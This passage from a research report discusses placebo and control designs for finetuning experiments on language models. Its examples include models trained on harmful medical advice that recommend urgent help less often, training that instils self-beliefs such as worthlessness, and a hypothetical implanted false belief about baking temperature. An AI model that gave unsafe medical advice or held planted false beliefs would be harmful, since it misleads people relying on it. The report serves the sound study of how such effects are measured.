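Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, finetuned a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on harmful medical advice. As a control, they finetuned a second copy of the original model with the same settings on correct medical advice. They then gave each model 93 descriptions of urgent medical problems and counted how often it recommended immediate help.

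| Model | Recommends immediate help | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | – | – |
| Trained on harmful advice | 10.8% | −18.3 | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Trained on correct advice | 36.6% | +7.5 | −4.3 to 18.3 |
| Harmful minus correct | | −25.8 | −37.6 to −14.0 |

Training on medical text in general did not cause the drop, since the placebo model, which was trained on correct advice, shows no sign of one. The contrast of −25.8 points is larger than the drop itself because the placebo model moved the other way, and correct advice may well teach a model to recommend immediate help. The contrast therefore compares harmful advice with correct advice, and would overstate the effect of harmful advice relative to text that teaches nothing about emergencies. This study also concerns behaviour rather than belief, and the comparison has no control items.

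A second placebo in the same paper undermined the claim that training on harmful advice had made a model unresponsive to warnings. Ciaperoni and colleagues added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each description. This made the original Llama 3.1 8B model recommend immediate help more often (95% interval 2 to 17 points), while the rate in the model trained on harmful advice only rose from 2.2% to 3.2%. But a model trained on creative writing didn't respond significantly to the words either, and the difference between the two finetuned models was only −3.2 points.

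The interval for the difference runs from −12.9 to 7.5 points, so it does not rule out a sizeable effect specific to the medical training. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the lost sensitivity is not specific to that training.

Only one of the placebo studies here concerns beliefs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set had about 343 reactions, all written from a single belief about oneself. The six beliefs used were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these three. The test presented new situations with six possible replies, one for each belief, and asked for kinds of response not covered in training, such as explaining why an event happened.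 The share of replies expressing the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%.

In three of the models, Wu and colleagues also trained on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events. This placebo raised the share of "worthy" replies by 24.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 13.9 and 15.6 points in the other two. Training on the "worthy" reactions added a further 5.0 to 16.7 points, so in the Llama model more than half of the apparent effect came from finetuning on neutral reactions. Still, training on each belief's own reactions had a larger effect than the placebo in every comparison.

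The average over all six beliefs does not reveal this problem. A model picks one reply per situation, so the placebo can only raise one belief by lowering others, and its effects sum to zero. Subtracting the placebo's effects leaves the average shift unchanged, even though it removes much of the shift for "worthy", so researchers need to report the comparison for each belief separately.

The other five beliefs served as rival targets. Among replies with the same positive or negative tone, the trained belief made up 46 to 52%, compared with the 33% expected if training had changed only the tone. Training on "unlovable" was an exception, raising "worthless" by 13.7 points and "unlovable" itself by only 9.5. Comparing with a neutral placebo alone could not have shown that this training had mostly instilled a neighbouring belief.

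Factual accuracy was the negative control because a model's beliefs about itself should not affect it. In the Llama and Gemma models, accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between negative and positive beliefs. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower for negative beliefs, so the intervention was not specific in that model.

Models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to believe they were capable, on questions that both could answer correctly. Without that option, the two kinds of model got almost the same number right. A researcher who used factual questions with an "I don't know" option as control items would have mistaken a lower willingness to answer for a loss of knowledge.

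Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses, much as this report does, but the beliefs they study are about the self and have no correct answer. The replies' scores may also have risen regardless of the situation. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral prompt, the shift in the Llama model fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

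### No placebo matches in every respect

Any control intervention differs from the real one in more than its target. Documents that give the correct cake temperature agree with what the model already knows, so training on them changes the weights less than the real intervention does. Training on more of them can make the weight changes equal, but then the amounts of text differ. A random vector of the same length as the real one may disturb the model less, and matching the disturbance requires a different length.

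A control intervention can also be noisy or too destructive. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares the damage from disabling chosen attention heads in three open models with the damage from disabling random heads in the same layers. When the task was to name who received an object, disabling five chosen heads in the OLMo model lowered accuracy by 32 points. Accuracy rose by 5 points in the first random draw, so the chosen heads seemed infinitely more important based on that draw alone. Over ten draws, disabling random heads lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3, so the chosen heads' effect was about five times as large.

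In the earliest layers, which process the input for every task, disabling random heads did nearly as much damage as disabling the chosen ones. When continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, the OLMo model lost 81 points with the chosen heads disabled and 57.5 with random ones disabled. When the control does this much damage, a small difference between it and the intervention is weak evidence against specificity.

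The objection is a good reason to distrust any single placebo, but it is weaker against several placebos that differ from the real intervention in different ways. Suppose a researcher implants the 450 °F belief and asks two-option questions. The target effect is 85 points and the control effect is 3, so the margin is 82. The researcher then tries four placebos.

| Placebo | Target effect | Control effect | Margin | Double comparison |
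|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random change to the weights, equal size | 2 | 2 | 0 | 82 |
| Documents giving 350 °F | −3 | 1 | −4 | 86 |
| Documents about fast honeybees | 9 | 4 | 5 | 77 |
| Documents giving 250 °F | 60 | 3 | 57 | 25 |

The double comparison is at least 77 points whether the control is the random change, the true documents or the honeybee documents. General damage could still explain the margin if it came from false documents about cakes but not from true documents about cakes or false documents about bees. Such damage is possible, but much less plausible than a weakness in one placebo.

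The documents giving 250 °F test a different claim. The model trained on them has learned to reject 350 °F, so it also tends to choose 450 °F when a question offers only those two options. Since the control effect is only 3 points, the low figure of 25 points reflects the lack of a third option rather than general damage.

A placebo that produces part of the intended change causes that part to be subtracted too, so the smallest double comparison is not necessarily the most accurate. Researchers should decide before the experiment which explanation each placebo is meant to rule out. If computing power allows only one placebo, the best choice is usually an unrelated falsehood implanted by the same recipe. It matches the real intervention in everything but the subject, and it directly tests whether any false text would have had the same effect.
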